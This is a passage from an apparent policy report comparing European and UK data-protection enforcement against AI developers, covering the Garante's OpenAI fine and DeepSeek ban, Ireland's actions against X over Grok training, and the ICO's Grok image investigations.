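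OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and a year later it annulled the whole decision. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) deals only with the first ground, that the Garante was the wrong authority. Under the EU's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company with an establishment in the EU normally answers to that country's regulator for cross-border processing. The DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante opened its proceedings.

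The Garante argued that it was still responsible for breaches that had already ended, and it sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first regulator has already made a final decision. The court added that a regulator's competence should not depend on first deciding whether each breach was over. It also noted that other national authorities had passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

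Lawyers disagree about what happens to the alleged breaches. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects them to go to the DPC. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, doubts that the DPC has power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment in Ireland. If it has none, no EU regulator can punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT. The court explained why the Garante had lost authority over the case, but not how the DPC could decide it.

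The Garante has temporarily removed its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) from its website, according to a notice on the decision's page. The Cross-Border Data Forum calls it the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI, although authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations. The Forum considered a further appeal by the Garante a real possibility. Three years of formal action therefore left other companies without a ruling they could rely on about training data.

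An ICO fine could not fail for the same reason, because the UK left the one-stop-shop with Brexit, but it could fail on other grounds. In the same week as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over targeted advertising. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

The Garante has continued to fine AI companies, and in July 2026 it fined the operator of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that the regulator found an inadequate privacy notice, a late DPIA and weak protection for children. These problems resemble those at Snap, which the ICO resolved without a fine.

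### DeepSeek in Italy

The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek, whose chatbot had gained millions of users within days of its release. The regulator asked the company for information on 28 January 2025 and imposed an urgent restriction two days later. The Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) announced that two DeepSeek companies, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing, had to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

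In its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, the Garante rejected DeepSeek's claim to be outside EU law. Existing users in Italy could still log in, so the company was offering them a service and the GDPR applied. The Garante also found that DeepSeek had breached its duty to cooperate by failing to explain the main features of its processing. Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* adds that DeepSeek had not appointed a representative in the EU and that, according to its privacy policy, it stored users' data in China.

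The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, which describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. The ban stops Italians from sending new conversations to the company unless they get round the block. It does not affect copies of DeepSeek's models that other organisations have downloaded and run themselves. It also does not remove anyone's data from the training set, so if an Italian were in the same position as the teacher in Leeds, her brother's post could still be in the model.

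### X and Grok in Ireland and the UK

In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The Cross-Border Data Forum says no lead EU regulator had used such powers over AI before. X suspended the use within days and agreed in September to make the suspension permanent, which ended the case.

A company that breaks an undertaking to a court risks punishment for contempt, so X's promise had a legal force that the promises to the ICO lack. But it covered only posts that X had collected over about three months in 2024. In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok, and said it would also examine transparency. The DPC went ahead even though the US president and members of his administration had described EU fines on American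 technology companies as a form of taxation (Free Malaysia Today, *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data*, 2025).

A similar dispute arose in November 2026, when the DPC asked X to stop training on information about other people that X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a report by POLITICO. The DPC did not need to go to court this time, perhaps because its earlier case had made X more willing to agree. But that case had not led X to check with the regulator before training on a new kind of personal data.

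At the start of 2026 people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children. On 7 January the ICO contacted X.AI and X Internet Unlimited Company, which runs the social network X, according to RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X's data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026). On 3 February the ICO (2026) opened formal investigations of both companies over the pictures, citing a risk of "significant potential harm to the public". It is examining whether they processed personal data lawfully and built adequate safeguards into Grok.

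The ICO had not finished its formal investigations by 8 October, eight months after they began. They cannot have caused X to restrict Grok's editing of pictures of real people, because X did that in mid-January, before they started. Ministers and Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, were already putting pressure on X at that time.

### The outcomes compared

| Case | Power used | Time taken | Result and any appeal | What changed |
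|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snap, My AI (UK) | Preliminary enforcement notice | 7 months from notice to closure | No fine or reprimand; no appeal | Fuller risk assessment, protections for teenagers |
| Clearview (UK) | £7.5 million fine and enforcement notice | More than 4 years since the fine | Jurisdiction upheld in 2025; permission to go to the Court of Appeal | Nothing known as a result of the order |
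| X and X.AI, Grok images (UK) | Formal investigations | 27 days from first contact to opening | Still open in October 2026 | X restricted image editing before the ICO opened its case |
| OpenAI, temporary ban (Italy) | Urgent order | About a month | Ban lifted on conditions | More visible privacy policy, training opt-out, age checks |
| OpenAI, fine (Italy) | €15 million fine and publicity order | 19 months from ban to fine, 16 more to judgment | Annulled because the Garante lacked competence | Nothing known as a result of the fine |
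| DeepSeek (Italy) | Urgent order | 2 days from questions to order | Still in force in March 2026 | Near-exclusion from the market, no reported change to training |
| X, public posts (Ireland) | High Court application | Days to suspension, about a month to the end | Undertaking to the court; no appeal | X stopped training on the disputed posts |

In the Snap, ChatGPT and X cases, the regulator threatened something the company was using at the time, and the company could keep or recover it by cooperating. A fine gives a company less reason to change its product quickly, since it can contest the fine and carry on. Critics who cite the ICO's low number of fines may therefore be using the wrong measure. A few more preliminary enforcement notices could have done more for people whose data is used in training than a few more fines.

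Fines can also remove the profit from a breach and deter other companies, and neither effect would appear in the last column. But a fine is a weak deterrent if a court has annulled it or the company has still not had to pay it after four years.

Most of the successful actions produced the same kinds of change as supervision: clearer notices, ways to object and better risk assessments. None made a developer remove anyone's data from a trained model. OpenAI's history suggests that neither method can be relied on to fix a company's practices permanently. OpenAI improved its privacy information under an Italian order in 2023, but in 2026 the ICO was still pressing it and other companies to improve their practices.

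### How far the cases apply to the ten developers

Regulators chose these cases because something had gone visibly wrong or because a company would not cooperate, so they are an unreliable guide to what enforcement would have achieved with ten companies that were answering questions. Suppose, for example, that urgent orders succeed in 80% of cases with an obvious breach but in only 30% of cases where the law is in dispute. A regulator that brings only obvious cases will succeed 80% of the time, but that figure would greatly overstate its chances in a disputed case.

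The ICO's concerns about the ten developers include both kinds of case. A company that gives people no usable way to object is in a weak position, as OpenAI was in Italy, and a preliminary notice would probably have worked quickly. An order based on Article 9's rules on special category data would threaten the business of training foundation models, so a developer would have every reason to fight it for as long as Clearview has fought its case. These cases therefore support earlier formal action on transparency and objections, but give little support for starting with special category data.

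Ireland offers a fairer comparison, because in summer 2024 its DPC objected to the same practice at two social media companies. Meta paused its training on public posts when the DPC asked, while X stopped only after the DPC went to court. Meta resumed 11 months later with better notices and filters. X permanently gave up the disputed posts, but by April 2025 the DPC was again investigating its training on public posts. Court action secured a firmer result for one set of data, while engagement secured better terms for later training. The companies differed in their willingness to cooperate, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the DPC's method, but it suggests that regulators should be able to use both.

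### When the ICO escalates

The ICO opened formal investigations, its toughest action against a developer, 27 days after its first contact over the Grok images. It was already supervising X.AI, but said in its statement that it acted because of reports of what people had made with Grok, which came from outside the supervision programme. That programme was about training data and may never have covered image editing.

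Other regulators were also taking action. Ofcom had opened its own case on 12 January, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in October. Two weeks after the ICO acted, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into the same kind of images. With three regulators acting within six weeks, the ICO ran little risk of appearing unusually hostile to AI. It would be much more isolated in bringing a formal case over health information in training data, and the people affected would probably not know enough to complain.

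The ICO does not always wait for a scandal before it acts. It threatened Snap with an order over the risks to teenagers before there was any comparable public outcry. Children were central to that case, as they were to the ICO's large fine on Reddit. For Meta's Muse agent, by contrast, the ICO settled for voluntary monitoring. These cases suggest that the ICO escalates when it sees a serious risk to children or harm that has already happened, and prefers to negotiate when the company cooperates and the risk is still uncertain.

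That leaves a gap for harm that is serious but hard to see. The DPC's 2025 inquiry into X's training data shows that a regulator can formally investigate training without waiting for disturbing outputs. The ICO has not announced a similar case against any of the ten.

Escalation may also have unintentionally reduced the demands on X.AI about its training data. Because the ICO paused its supervision of the company, X.AI did not have to join the other developers in improving its training notices in October. The ICO has described its formal investigations as focusing on sexualised images. Unless they also cover scraping, X.AI may have faced fewer demands about its training data than the ten developers that cooperated, even though it is in the most serious trouble with the ICO. The Irish inquiry will not address this for people in the UK, since it concerns users in the EU and the wider European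 Economic Area.

### DeepSeek's place among the ten

DeepSeek appears on the ICO's list beside Apple and Microsoft, while the Garante treats it as a company that refused to answer basic questions. *Establish, Then Escape?* counts about a dozen European authorities investigating it in parallel. In October 2026, the US government ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems on national security grounds, according to Blasting News' *USA blocca DeepSeek AI per sicurezza nazionale* (2026), published 12 days after the ICO's announcement.

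These positions conflict less than they appear to. The American order protects government systems for national security reasons, which are outside the ICO's remit. The Italian order concerned chatbot users' data, whereas the ICO's programme concerned the data used to train models. DeepSeek could have explained its training better without changing where it stores conversations.

The company may also have become more cooperative since January 2025. It suspended new downloads in South Korea that February after the country's regulator raised concerns, and resumed them in April after revising its privacy policy. If the ICO obtained answers that the Garante could not, this would be one of the best results of supervision.

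It is still a separate question whether storing data in China complies with the UK GDPR's rules on sending data abroad. The DPC's fine on TikTok was also about sending data abroad. Press accounts of the October announcement do not mention whether DeepSeek promised anything about these transfers.
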